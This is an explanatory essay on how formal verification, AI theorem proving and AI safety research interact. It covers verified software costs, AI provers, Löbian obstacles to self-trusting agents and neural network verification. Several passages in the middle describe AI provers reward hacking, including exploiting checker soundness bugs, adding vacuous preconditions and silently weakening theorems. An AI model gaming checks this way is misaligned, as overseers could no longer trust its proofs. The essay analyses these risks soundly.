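# Cooperation between formal verification, AI theorem proving and AI safety research

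## The three research communities and the tools they share

Formal verification means proving that a system satisfies a stated property in every case its mathematical model covers, with a computer checking the proof. Researchers in AI theorem proving build AI systems that find such proofs. AI safety researchers try to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. The three fields have separate histories and different ideas of what makes a good result, but they increasingly share a kind of software called a proof assistant. People or AI systems write definitions and proofs in it, and the computer checks each step. Well-known proof assistants include Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and HOL4.

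Formal verification researchers study programs, chips and protocols, and they aim to prove computer-checked theorems about systems that people use. Their best-known results include seL4, the verified core of an operating system, and CompCert, a verified compiler for the C programming language. Results on that scale stayed rare. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, describes working mainly in the field from 2003 to 2015 and then moving to fuzzing (throwing random inputs at a program to see what breaks), because fuzzing found real bugs in projects of millions of lines and formal methods did not scale to projects that size. A fellow student had once told him that "nobody is ever going to use this stuff". This community most plainly wants AI to help write proofs, since writing them by hand has always limited what it could verify. It could also want safety researchers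 to suggest targets that are worth the effort of verifying.

Researchers in AI theorem proving adopted these tools for a different reason. In *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, Polu and Sutskever (2020) compared proving theorems to playing Go because in both, a machine can automatically check whether an attempt succeeded and generate new problems to train on. That makes progress easy to measure, at first by the share of unseen theorems a system proves, and later by olympiad medals and open problems. The field lacks formal material to work with, however. *CSLib* (2026), which describes a Lean library for computer science, identifies the abstractions available in a proof assistant as the bottleneck for AI provers and offers its own formalisations as training data.

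Safety researchers have the least clear measure of success, because they succeed when a harm does not happen. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), a key technical question is whether AI systems are faithful to human goals and act on them reliably across different inputs and environments. Proof appeals to safety researchers because it covers every case in its model, while testing can only sample the inputs. They in turn contribute a concern about reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on a test or training signal without doing what its designers wanted. This concern extends to proof checkers, which are also tests in this sense.

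### A function that fails on one input

Suppose a programmer needs the absolute value of a whole number and writes this in C:

```c
int abs(int x) {
  if (x >= 0) return x;
  return -x;
}
```

The programmer tries 5, 0 and −5 and gets 5, 0 and 5. Every line has now run at least once, and the function looks finished.

Verifying the function first requires a specification, a precise statement in a formal language of what the system must or must not do. The simplest candidate is that the result is never negative: `result >= 0`. The proof has two cases. If x is zero or more, the function returns x, which meets the specification. If x is negative, it returns −x, which should be positive, but the proof fails in this case. CppVerify's *Your first verified function*, a tutorial for a C++ verification tool, uses this example. The verifier rejects the function and reports the smallest 32-bit integer,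 −2,147,483,648, as a counterexample.

The problem comes from how computers store integers. Thirty-two bits give 2³² patterns. Half represent the negative numbers from −2³¹ to −1, and the other half represent zero and the positive numbers, so the largest positive number is 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647, and +2,147,483,648 cannot be represented. Hardware usually negates a number by flipping every bit and adding one, which turns −2,147,483,648 (a one followed by thirty-one zeros) back into itself. The C standard leaves the result undefined. In Java, the absolute value of −2,147,483,648 is defined as −2,147,483,648, which OpenJDK's *add Math.absExact* calls "surprising, but true" in proposing a stricter method that raises an error instead.

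A batch of a million random tests has about a 1 in 4,300 chance of including the bad input. A tester could instead try all 4.3 billion inputs to this function. But a function with two 32-bit arguments has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take nearly 600 years.

To repair the proof, the tutorial adds a precondition (a requirement on the caller) that x be at least −2,147,483,647, and the verifier then accepts the function. Cuoq, in *Example for jessie*, gave a user of the Frama-C verification tools the same advice, joking that one can make a function correct by changing the contract. Kosmatov, Prevosto and Signoles (2013), in *Proof of Programs with Frama-C*, warn against changing a specification just to suit the verification. Both have a point. The precondition makes callers responsible for avoiding the bad input, but the function's body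 is unchanged and still misbehaves on it, so the bug can still occur if some caller is unverified.

A function can also pass verification and still have a bug if its specification is too weak. A function that always returns 7 satisfies `result >= 0`, so Kosmatov and colleagues also require the result to equal x when x is non-negative and −x when it is negative. A bug can also go undetected if the tool models C inaccurately. A tool that treated C integers as unbounded would accept the original function with no precondition, but the proof would be valid only for unbounded integers, not for the bounded ones the chip uses.

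A proof's trusted base is everything that must be right for the proof to mean anything in practice: the checker, the specification, the model of the hardware and the assumptions. Klein, Andronick and colleagues listed their assumptions explicitly in *seL4*. They assumed that the C compiler, the hand-written assembly code, the hardware and the start-up code were correct, and described their achievement as taking 7,500 lines of C "out of the equation". An attacker would have to look at what remained. The team later removed the compiler from the list by proving that the compiled program matches the C source.

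### Finding a proof and checking it

Proofs longer than the two-case absolute-value proof need invention, as a small example from Polu and Sutskever shows. Their AI prover, GPT-f, worked in Metamath, a proof language whose single rule is to substitute terms for the variables in a theorem already in the library so that the result matches the goal exactly. Suppose the goal is 3 + 2 = 5. One theorem that applies is transitivity: if A = B and B = C, then A = C. Matching it to the goal fixes A as 3 + 2 and C as 5, but B could be 6 − 1, 10 / 2 or any of infinitely many other expressions. The library's proof uses 4 + 1, which works because the library defines 5 as 4 + 1, so only 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 remains to be proved. Somebody had to think of 4 + 1, but checking the step only requires comparing symbols, and a complete Metamath checker fits in several hundred lines of code.

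The gap between finding a proof and checking one widens as proofs get longer. GPT-f sampled 32 candidate steps for each goal. If all 32 were usable every time, a ten-step proof would be one path among 32¹⁰, or about 10¹⁵, while a checker given the right path would have only ten steps to check. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) recounts that Church and Turing each showed in the 1930s that no algorithm, even with unlimited time, can decide for every mathematical statement whether it has a proof.

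The kernel of a proof assistant is the small part that checks every proof, and the rest of the system depends on its correctness. (It is unrelated to an operating system kernel such as seL4.) Users can build any amount of automation on top, because the kernel still has to check whatever the automation produces. A soundness bug is a fault that lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement. Klein and colleagues thought it extremely unlikely that such a bug affected their proof, and noted that a doubter could write a separate checker for Isabelle in a few hundred lines. Lean, however, did have a soundness bug in 2026.

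If the kernel is sound, it does not matter who or what wrote the proof. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a funding call from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), states that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". The AI prover writes an attempt, reads the error message if the checker rejects it, and tries again, for hours if necessary. A hallucinated step wastes time and electricity, but Donaldson argues that it can do nothing worse as long as the checker works correctly.

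The argument covers only the proof. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (2026) gives four conditions for accepting an AI's proof: it compiles, it leaves no obligation unproved, it relies only on accepted axioms, and it proves the intended statement. Software can check the first three. The fourth depends on what somebody meant, and *ProofStudio* (2026) gives it a separate name, validation. An AI prover with permission to edit the specification of the absolute-value function could add a precondition that no number satisfies, which would make every claim about the result provable but worthless. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* reports a milder form of this problem, in which language models silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog on Lean for mathematicians, therefore recommends a set of tests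 before relying on AI-generated Lean code.

### What verification used to cost

Until recently, people had to search for proofs themselves. Verifying seL4 took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) attributes 20.5 person-years to the proof that the C code follows its specification, 0.4 to an optimised route for passing messages, 4.1 to security properties and 2 to the compiled binary. Designing and writing the kernel had taken 2.2 person-years. The 9,300 lines include 600 of assembly code, which the proof assumes is correct.

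The team's own website, Trustworthy Systems, gives another total of about 25 person-years, including design and implementation. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, uses the figure of 20 person-years for the original 2009 proof and calculates that each line of C required 23 lines of proof and half a person-day. Some of this effort was needed only because the project came first. About nine of the 20 person-years went into general tools and libraries, and the team expected that a similar kernel would need only six.

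The proof about the C code exposed 144 defects that testing had missed. Student projects and work on a version for another processor had already revealed 16 before the proof began in earnest. Most of the 144 were slips such as typos or misreadings of the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. Maintaining the proof also took substantial work. One new feature that changed less than 5% of the code took about a person-year to re-verify because it broke properties that proofs elsewhere in the kernel relied on.

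CompCert's proof contains about 100,000 lines of Coq and took six person-years, according to Leroy, Blazy and colleagues (2016) in *CompCert*. (Smaller figures, such as 42,000 lines, refer to an earlier version.) Its specification, called semantic preservation, requires the compiled program's observable behavior (its input and output and whether it halts) to be something the source program allowed. C lets a compiler choose which of two functions in a sum to call first, so a program in which one prints "f" and the other "g" may correctly print either "fg" or "gf", and the theorem has to permit both. It also has to make an exception for source programs that contain an error with no defined outcome, such as writing past the end of an array.

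At these prices, most software went unverified. Kleppmann argues that the bugs were expected to cost less than the proofs that would remove them, and that users bore much of the cost of the bugs anyway. Verification was still used in some cases where failure is intolerable, including DARPA's HACMS programme, which put formally hardened software into a crewed helicopter.

### AI provers from 2020 to 2026

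In 2020, GPT-f proved 56% of about a thousand Metamath theorems held back from its training, compared with 21% for the best earlier system on the same library. It also found some new, short proofs that Metamath's maintainers accepted into the main library. Polu and Sutskever believed this was the first time a mathematical community had adopted proofs from a deep-learning system. The proofs were of library lemmas, and many were a few steps long.

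Competition problems came next. In *Prove2Me*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) trace this work through Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, to Aristotle, from the company Harmonic. At the 2025 olympiad, three AI systems performed at gold-medal level, and Aristotle supplied Lean proofs for all its solutions.

Donaldson dates the real change to the general-purpose models of late 2025. With AI help, he proved a sizeable theorem in Lean, which he had never used before. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* describes how a developer of CertiRocq, a verified compiler, had an AI agent write a 7,800-line correctness proof in about four days. A comparable proof had taken several months by hand. The comparison favors the AI a little, because the agent had the earlier proof to imitate and the developer explained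 things whenever it got stuck. Still, the developer had once attempted this proof and set it aside as too much work.

By 2026 the same methods had reached research mathematics. AI agents translated a 500-page graduate textbook on combinatorics into Lean in about a week. This is an example of autoformalisation, in which AI translates ordinary mathematical text or requirements into a formal language. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, about 45% of them with some Lean code. OpenAI has withdrawn three of the papers over a sign error, and Xena notes that none of the three had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that Lean code helps prevent errors, because if it made no difference, there would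 still be about a one in six chance that all three papers lacked it.

### When cooperation is productive

None of this progress is automatically progress in AI safety. Cooperation can reasonably be called productive if it yields something neither side would have produced alone and lowers an AI risk that one can name. The CertiRocq proof meets the first condition, since the researcher had given up on it and the agent needed the researcher's earlier technique. But it is hard to name an AI risk that the proof lowered. "Better software" is too vague an answer, because almost any work in computer science could be described that way.

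People who propose to combine proofs with AI have at least three aims, and the risks differ. Some want to prove things about AI systems themselves, for example that a neural network's output stays within certain bounds, or that an AI agent cannot take a forbidden action. This bears directly on the harm an AI system might do, but it has the hardest specification problem, because nobody has a formal definition of being faithful to human goals, whereas a property like `result >= 0` takes one line to write.

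Others want to use AI to prove things about other software. *CSLib* names two risks this could reduce: attackers using AI to break the world's software, and engineers accepting vulnerable code from AI coding tools without noticing. The threat from attackers is no longer speculative. ARIA cites Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine by connecting to it. Using AI to verify software can be mistaken for verifying AI itself. Donaldson's project, Keystone, uses AI to help verify the software that serves language models to their users. The project is also concerned with leaks between customers who share a chip. A finished proof would show that the server computes the function defined by its model's weights, but not whether the text the model produces is harmful.

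The remaining aim is to make proof checking safe from AI-written proofs. A human author who finds a soundness bug usually does so by accident and reports it. An AI prover rewarded for every accepted proof is also rewarded for finding and exploiting such bugs, and it can make far more attempts than any person. ARIA's call lists the proof infrastructure among its targets for verification, alongside the software that runs AI models. If a checker can be made to accept an invalid proof, every other proof it has accepted comes into doubt, including any proof about an AI system.

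## A 2015 joint project on programs that trust their successors

A faulty proof checker is especially dangerous when a program uses it to decide whether to replace itself. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, give the example of an operating system that can install new versions of itself but must never overwrite a certain file. Benja Fallenstein worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Ramana Kumar was finishing a Cambridge doctorate on software that verifies itself and did his proofs in HOL4.

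One safe design installs a new version only if there is a proof that it protects the file and it keeps the old replacement mechanism, including the proof checker, unchanged. Engineers then have to verify the checker only once, but the system can never improve it. A more general design would accept a new version with a different checker, given a proof that this version and everything it goes on to install will protect the file. The argument would have to be roughly that the new version installs only what someone has proved safe, so whatever it installs is safe. This argument fails at the step from "proved safe" to "safe", even though that step looks harmless.

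A self-improving AI system would be in the same position. In Kumar's description, reported by Creighton (2019) in *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*, a parent agent turns itself into a child agent, and the parent's effects on the world include everything its descendants do. If the child is the better reasoner, the parent cannot work out the child's decisions in advance and can only reason in general terms about how the child decides. MIRI called this problem Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

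### Why a consistent system cannot vouch for itself

Let T be a proof system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Proofs are finite strings of symbols, and numbers can encode strings, so T can express statements about its own proofs. Let Prov(P) be the statement "T has a proof of P". To trust itself, T would have to prove Prov(P) → P for every statement P.

When P is 0 = 1, which T can refute, Prov(P) → P amounts to "T has no proof of 0 = 1". This is the same as saying that T is consistent, because an inconsistent system can prove anything. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency, so T cannot prove even this one instance of self-trust unless it is inconsistent.

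Löb's theorem covers the other instances: if T proves Prov(P) → P, then T proves P. In other words, T can vouch for its proofs of P only when it can already prove P outright. The theorem follows from Gödel's in a few steps:

1. Suppose T proves Prov(P) → P but cannot prove P.
2. Add "P is false" to T as an axiom. The enlarged system is consistent, because a contradiction would have given T a proof of P.
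3. The enlarged system can reason backwards from "P is false" and Prov(P) → P to the conclusion that T has no proof of P.
4. But if T has no proof of P, then adding "P is false" to T causes no contradiction. The enlarged system has just proved its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. So T must be able to prove P after all.

Adding self-trust as an axiom does not help. The axiom "whatever T proves is true" produces a stronger system that trusts T, but the axiom does not cover proofs that use it, so the stronger system still cannot trust all of its own proofs. If the axiom did cover them, then by Löb's theorem the system could prove every statement, including that an update which overwrites the file is safe.

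Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) called this the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, which studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, in a repeating pattern like tiles. One partial way around it is descending trust, as Kumar and Fallenstein (2017) call it in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*. A system T100 trusts the proofs of a weaker system T99, which trusts T98, and so on. Each successor has to use a weaker logic than its parent, and eventually no further successor can be trusted.

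### A copy of HOL inside HOL

HOL stands for higher-order logic, a logic for making statements about all functions and sets as well as all numbers. Kumar and other colleagues had already defined HOL's rules inside HOL4, giving an "inner HOL" that they could prove theorems about in the "outer HOL". They had also proved that every theorem provable in inner HOL is true in every model of it. A model gives each symbol a meaning, built out of sets, that makes the axioms true.

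That theorem is useful only if a model exists. By Gödel's theorem, HOL cannot prove that it has a model if it is consistent, because that would prove its own consistency. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore assumed a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an uncountable size too large to reach by taking all the subsets of a smaller set or by combining a smaller number of smaller sets. They built their model from this assumption, which set theorists commonly study. Similarly, *Lean4Lean* recounts a consistency proof for Lean that assumes any finite number of inaccessible cardinals, and the 2026 consistency proof for a Lean checker also assumes a theory stronger than the one it covers.

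They also had to make sure that the model gives each word its ordinary meaning. A proof that inner HOL's "Safe" holds is no use if the model interprets "Safe" as something else. Their software takes a statement in outer HOL, builds its inner copy and proves that the two have matching meanings, working up from the smallest parts of the statement. The automation took about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of supporting proof.

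The result is a reflection principle, a theorem stating that if P is provable, then P is true. If inner HOL proves the copy of P, then the copy is true in the model, and since the meanings match, P is true. The software can produce such a theorem even for a false P, but this is harmless because inner HOL will never prove a false P as long as the assumption about the cardinal holds.

The principle works only once, though, because proofs in inner HOL may use HOL's ordinary axioms but not the assumption that an inaccessible cardinal exists. If the inner proofs may assume one such cardinal, the outer argument has to assume two. In general, n cardinals inside require n + 1 outside, so this is another countdown, with one fewer cardinal at each level.

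### Model polymorphism

Fallenstein's way out, called model polymorphism, never fixes the number. Let LCA(t) be the assumption that there are t inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the last. (The exact definition also sets a minimum size for the smallest case.) Let Safe(t, v) mean that system v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely through t updates. The operating system installs v only with a proof of this statement:

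*For every t, if LCA(t) holds, then Safe(t, v).*

The original system, v₀, turns out to satisfy the same statement:

1. For t = 0, engineers verify directly that v₀ behaves safely before any update.
2. For t + 1 updates, assume LCA(t + 1). The first update installs some v that came with the required proof.
3. The reflection principle uses up one cardinal in passing from "provable" to "true". The t cardinals that remain satisfy the condition LCA(t) in the statement about v, so Safe(t, v) holds.
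4. Since v₀ is safe until the first update and v is safe for t updates after that, v₀ is safe for t + 1.

Each time a program trusts its successor, it uses up one cardinal, but one fewer update remains, so the two changes cancel. The successor's designers can reuse the argument with the same t left unspecified, so no version has to use a weaker logic than its parent's.

Concluding that v₀ is safe for any number of updates still requires accepting LCA(t) for every t. The existence of a Mahlo cardinal, a still stronger assumption, is enough to build a model in which this holds. In a working system, these cardinals would probably be less worrying than other parts of the trusted base, such as the hardware or the definition of "safe". Model polymorphism also avoids the problem of an agent putting off its goal forever because each version leaves the work to the next. However, *Vingean Reflection*,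 a post on open problems in the area, reports that researchers did not regard model polymorphism as the definitive solution.

### What they built and what each side gained

Fallenstein and Kumar implemented both reflection principles in HOL4, the one that works once and the one with t left open, but they did not build a self-replacing operating system. "Safe" was a placeholder for any property with two arguments, and their simple example was "v is not t + 1". An outside reviewer for Open Philanthropy, which was assessing MIRI for a grant, pointed out that the paper had no case study and apparently no runnable proof checker inside HOL, which a self-updating program would need. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, agreed in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016).

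The Future of Life Institute then gave Kumar a $36,750 grant, *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, to implement a toy model of such an agent. He and Fallenstein chose Botworld, a simulated grid in which robots can inspect, build, reprogram and destroy one another. In their agent, a complicated, untrusted "suggester" would propose an action along with a proof that it was no worse than a default action. A simple "verifier" would check the proof and fall back on the default if the check failed.

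By 2017 they had formalised Botworld, designed the agent and partly proved it correct. The verifier needed to run whatever suggester it received, but verified tools for running new code on the fly were still a research topic, so they pasted the suggester's code into the verifier's. The suggester's proofs also had to include an entire internal copy of Botworld, and the reflection software slowed down disproportionately as the number of definitions grew. Kumar and Fallenstein had proposed an agent that turns itself into a provably safe agent of the same design. They described the project they ended up with as discovering how far theorem-proving technology was from making this possible. Kumar estimated that the work would take four more person-years, on top of more than 25 already spent on the underlying tools, and the grant would not have paid for even one of those four years.

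MIRI did learn about the engineering difficulties from this. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that theory alone might give researchers a poor sense of where they lie, and that the most important one came from HOL's polymorphism, its use of variables that stand for types. One such variable stood for the whole universe of sets in the model. The universe cannot contain a copy of itself, so the reflection software cannot process any statement that mentions the universe. Applying the principle twice in the obvious way required assuming that the universe was smaller than itself.

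The theorem-proving side gained a reflection tool and a cleaner foundation, since Fallenstein and Kumar showed that a standard assumption from set theory implies the ones behind the earlier soundness proof. Kumar was already interested in self-verification before the collaboration, and papers leading towards a verified HOL prover go back to 2013. His dissertation, *Self-compilation and self-verification* (2016), presents a verified compiler for a programming language called CakeML. CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* describes the working prover that resulted, with a proof in HOL4 that every theorem its machine code outputs is valid in higher-order logic. Candle also runs the CakeML compiler inside itself, which is close to what the Botworld agent lacked. However, MIRI deserves little credit for Candle, and the proof does not make Candle trust itself, because it was carried out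 in a different system.

Soares had also hoped to encourage the verification community to work on tools for systems that modify themselves. The clearest sign of movement between the fields is that Kumar himself was a safety researcher at DeepMind by 2019. He told Creighton that proving a theorem about several steps of self-reflection had been a massive undertaking, and that the team had built much of the necessary infrastructure. Neither field would have produced this work alone, but it did not make any deployed AI system safer.

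### Whether real AI systems need proofs to trust themselves

One of Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted that the problem would ever arise in practice, expecting AI agents to be "heuristic reasoners" that use logic when it helps but do not depend on proofs. Paul Christiano, another of its technical advisers, had made this case at length in the Arbital essay *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*. He argued that people have no axiom that whatever they believe is true. They trust themselves as far as their track record warrants, much as they trust a wise colleague, and change their minds when they see new evidence. An AI system that estimated things as well as people do could judge a proposed successor in the same way, and earlier versions could watch the new one at work.

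Christiano also questioned whether self-improvement needs the near-certainty of a proof. Ten successive improvements of 30% make a system more than 13 times as productive, so the original designers might have to worry about tens of changes, rather than billions, before their work was obsolete. His argument assumes an agent that already shares human values, which nobody knows how to guarantee. He thought researchers would probably solve stable self-improvement on the way to human-level AI, and could probably delegate it safely to an AI of that level, so he preferred to work on other parts of the safety problem.

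Soares replied that heuristics approximate something, and that they probably won't work if the thing they approximate wouldn't. Self-reference causes trouble outside formal logic too, so he thought designers should know which kinds are reliable. He also insisted that MIRI had no plan to build AI out of theorem provers, and said it used logic because that was the best available tool for studying how a program could reason about programs. He responded to the suggestion that a long enough countdown would work by saying that finite methods treat the symptom without explaining it.

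He also conceded that people would probably be unable to prove strong claims about the AI systems they build, and that principled reasoning with probabilities would probably not run into the same obstacle. MIRI was already moving toward such reasoning with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The remaining disagreement was mostly about whether AI can be made safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, a serious question that a reflection principle for HOL does little to settle.

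Open Philanthropy's advisers largely sided with the sceptics. They strongly agreed that MIRI's theoretical work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. The funder called the HOL paper a "notable exception" among MIRI results that its reviewers found unimpressive, though it had trouble finding anyone qualified to review the paper. Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave it $500,000.

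Machine learning did go on to produce the most capable systems, but model polymorphism hardly applies to them. Training changes a neural network's weights to improve a score, without requiring a proof, and nobody could yet write the definition of "safe" that such a proof would need. Kumar and Fallenstein had anticipated the second problem in their 2017 slides, where they called proofs about AI "premature" because the specifications were still unclear.

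The obstacle still comes up in research on self-improvement. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) cites it as a reason to replace exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. *Math for AI safety* (2026) offers mathematicians a version for programs that can search only proofs of limited length. It asks how long the shortest proof of P might have to be, given a proof of Prov(P) → P that is k symbols long. An answer could show when the obstacle matters for a program with finite computing time.

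Builders of self-modifying agents can also avoid the problem by preventing the agent from changing its proof checker. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes an AI prover that rewrites its own tools and working methods, but gets credit for a theorem only when a fixed, trusted copy of Lean accepts the proof. This resembles the simpler of the two operating systems, the one that may never change its checker. Löb's theorem is not an obstacle here because the agent never has to prove that a new checker can be trusted. But Lean checks only the theorems the agent proves, so this setup does not prove that the agent's changes to itself are safe.

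## Proofs about trained neural networks

Fallenstein and Kumar wanted a program to reason about successors that did not exist yet. A trained neural network is an easier subject for a theorem because it is a fixed function, consisting of a list of numbers (the weights) and a recipe for combining them with an input. In principle, a researcher can verify it in the same way as an absolute-value function. This is difficult because the weights, often millions of them, come from training rather than from a programmer's design that a proof could follow.

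Most of the research concerns one property, local robustness. For more than a decade, researchers have known how to fool image classifiers with changes too small for a person to notice, and a proof of local robustness rules out such changes around one particular image. Suppose a network f takes an image x (a list of numbers) and gives each possible label a score, and the label with the highest score is its answer. The network is locally robust at an image x₀ with label c, within a radius ε, if this holds:

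*For every x in which each number differs from the matching number in x₀ by at most ε, f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every label j other than c.*

Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, consists of 3,072 color values on a scale from 0 to 255. If every value can stay the same or move one step up or down, the image has about 3³⁰⁷² versions, a number with more than 1,400 digits, so testing can only sample them.

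### Bounds and cases

Many networks consist largely of copies of a unit called ReLU, which outputs its input if that input is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, two units that both compute ReLU(x), and an output equal to the first unit minus the second. The output is always 0. Suppose somebody wants to prove that it never exceeds 0.1.

The method that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, which tracks only the lowest and highest values each unit could take. Both units lie between 0 and 1, so their difference lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1. This bound is correct but useless, because the method does not account for the same x feeding both units and so allows one to be 1 while the other is 0.

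Splitting into cases gives the right answer because a ReLU is linear within each case, so ordinary algebra applies. If x ≥ 0, both units output x, and x − x = 0. If x < 0, both output 0, and the difference is again 0. One split was enough here because both units switch on at the same point. In general, each of n units may be on or off separately, which gives up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

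A compromise is to enclose each ReLU between two straight lines. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never above (x + 1)/2 and never below x/2. The output is therefore at most (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 1/2 and, by symmetry, at least −1/2. This range is half as wide as the first one and requires no splitting. The lower line can have any slope from 0 to 1, but slopes of 0 and 1 both give the useless bound of 1 again. Bound-based verifiers tune these slopes automatically and split a unit into cases only if the bounds are still too loose.

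Solver-based verifiers instead encode the network and the negation of the desired property as exact constraints, then search for an input that satisfies them all. Such an input is a counterexample, and if none exists, the property holds. Reluplex, which Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues published in 2017, did this by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities. It let a unit's output temporarily differ from the value its ReLU would give, corrected the mismatch, and split into cases only for units that needed repeated corrections.

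Both approaches came out of formal verification. The bounding methods adapt abstract interpretation. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) describes this as a theory of soundly approximating a program's behavior, so that an analyst can verify the program without running it.

Reluplex's test case was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 ReLU units, five inputs (such as the distance to the other aircraft) and five outputs, one for each possible advisory. The lowest output determines the advice. One of the properties requires the output for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold whenever the other aircraft is distant and much slower. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the original checks took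 between seconds and days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 checks with a limit of 116 seconds per check. The property being checked held in 139, and the tools found inputs that violate it in the other 47.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP gives every tool the same networks, properties and time limits. The winner, α,β-CROWN, is a bound-based verifier whose developers are mainly at the University of Illinois. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

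That overall rate is not very informative. Almost a third of the problems involve tiny sentence classifiers, and a deliberately basic tool called SuperSimple, which its author entered as a baseline, solved 46%. The results for particular networks vary much more:

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor controller | 275 | Stability | 80 of 80 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Paraphrases get the same label | 1,080 of 1,080 |
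| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Suitable advice | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Local robustness | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Local robustness | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Robustness to changes in one or more pixels | 18 of 18 |

Networks can be hard to verify for reasons other than size. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet the winner settled all the VGG-16 problems, though some of them allow only a single pixel to change. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, multiply computed quantities together, and straight lines approximate such products poorly. The vision transformers in the competition have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Their designers had also removed the cases that a simple method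 could prove, so the remaining ones are harder than average.

Another tool, ACT, reported that the transformers were robust in all 200 cases. These answers may be correct, but the designers had also removed the cases where they found a counterexample, so a tool that always answered "robust" could get the same score. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other networks.

The largest language models with published weights have around a trillion parameters, more than 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and about 13 million times as many as the larger of the two vision transformers.

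Training a network to be easier to verify makes it less accurate. Ordinary networks classify more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Konstantin Kaulen trained networks to be provably robust to changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel value. The most accurate one classified 85% of images correctly. Another classified 84% correctly and was provably both correct and robust on 66%. For changes of up to 8/255, accuracy fell to about 57% and the share provably correct and robust fell to about 35%.

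Verifiers can be wrong. Most are large programs without a small kernel, so users must trust all the code. Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN, 94 from NeuralSAT and 955 from Agate, an early prototype with a last-minute bug in the code that reports counterexamples. Rounding is another source of error, because most of the proofs concern exact real numbers while computers round. Earlier competitions had a rule allowing small numerical errors, which could count one tool's proof of a property and another tool's counterexample to it as both correct. The organisers tightened this rule in 2026.

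Second place went to Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In the main track, it settled 3,108 problems with no incorrect answers. This is good evidence that AI can speed up building verification tools, at least under an expert's direction (Bak had already written another verifier, nnenum). But a clean record on 3,373 problems is only a test result. In the long run, the organisers want every tool to back each report that a property holds with a proof that a separate program can check.

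### Learned certificates for controllers

Local robustness concerns a single answer, but a network that flies a drone acts many times a second, and each action changes the situation it faces next. If a verifier follows all possible flights step by step, its bounds tend to widen at every step until they are useless.

Control engineers get around this with a certificate, a mathematical object that proves a property and is hard to find but easy to check. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which assigns every state of the system a number that is lowest at the target and decreases at every step. Let x be a drone's displacement from its target in metres, and suppose the controller halves x every second. The function V(x) = x² then drops to x²/4, which is smaller than x² unless the drone is already at the target. This inequality shows, without any simulation, that the drone approaches its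 target from any starting point.

Similarly, a barrier function proves that a system stays safe. It is zero or negative wherever the system may start, positive wherever the system would be unsafe, and no step can take it from zero or below to a positive value. If the drone starts within one metre of the target and must stay within two, B(x) = |x| − 1 is a barrier function. Halving |x| cannot make B positive, so the drone stays within one metre of the target.

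These functions are hard to find by hand for realistic systems, so researchers train a second network to serve as the function, often together with the controller. A verifier then checks the inequalities for every state in some region, and any counterexample it finds can be used in the next round of training. ARIA plans to support such neural certificates in its tools, with AI doing the search while "the checker stays small and trusted". That is still an aspiration. Anyone can check that x²/4 is less than x², but checking a neural certificate takes a large tool like α,β-CROWN.

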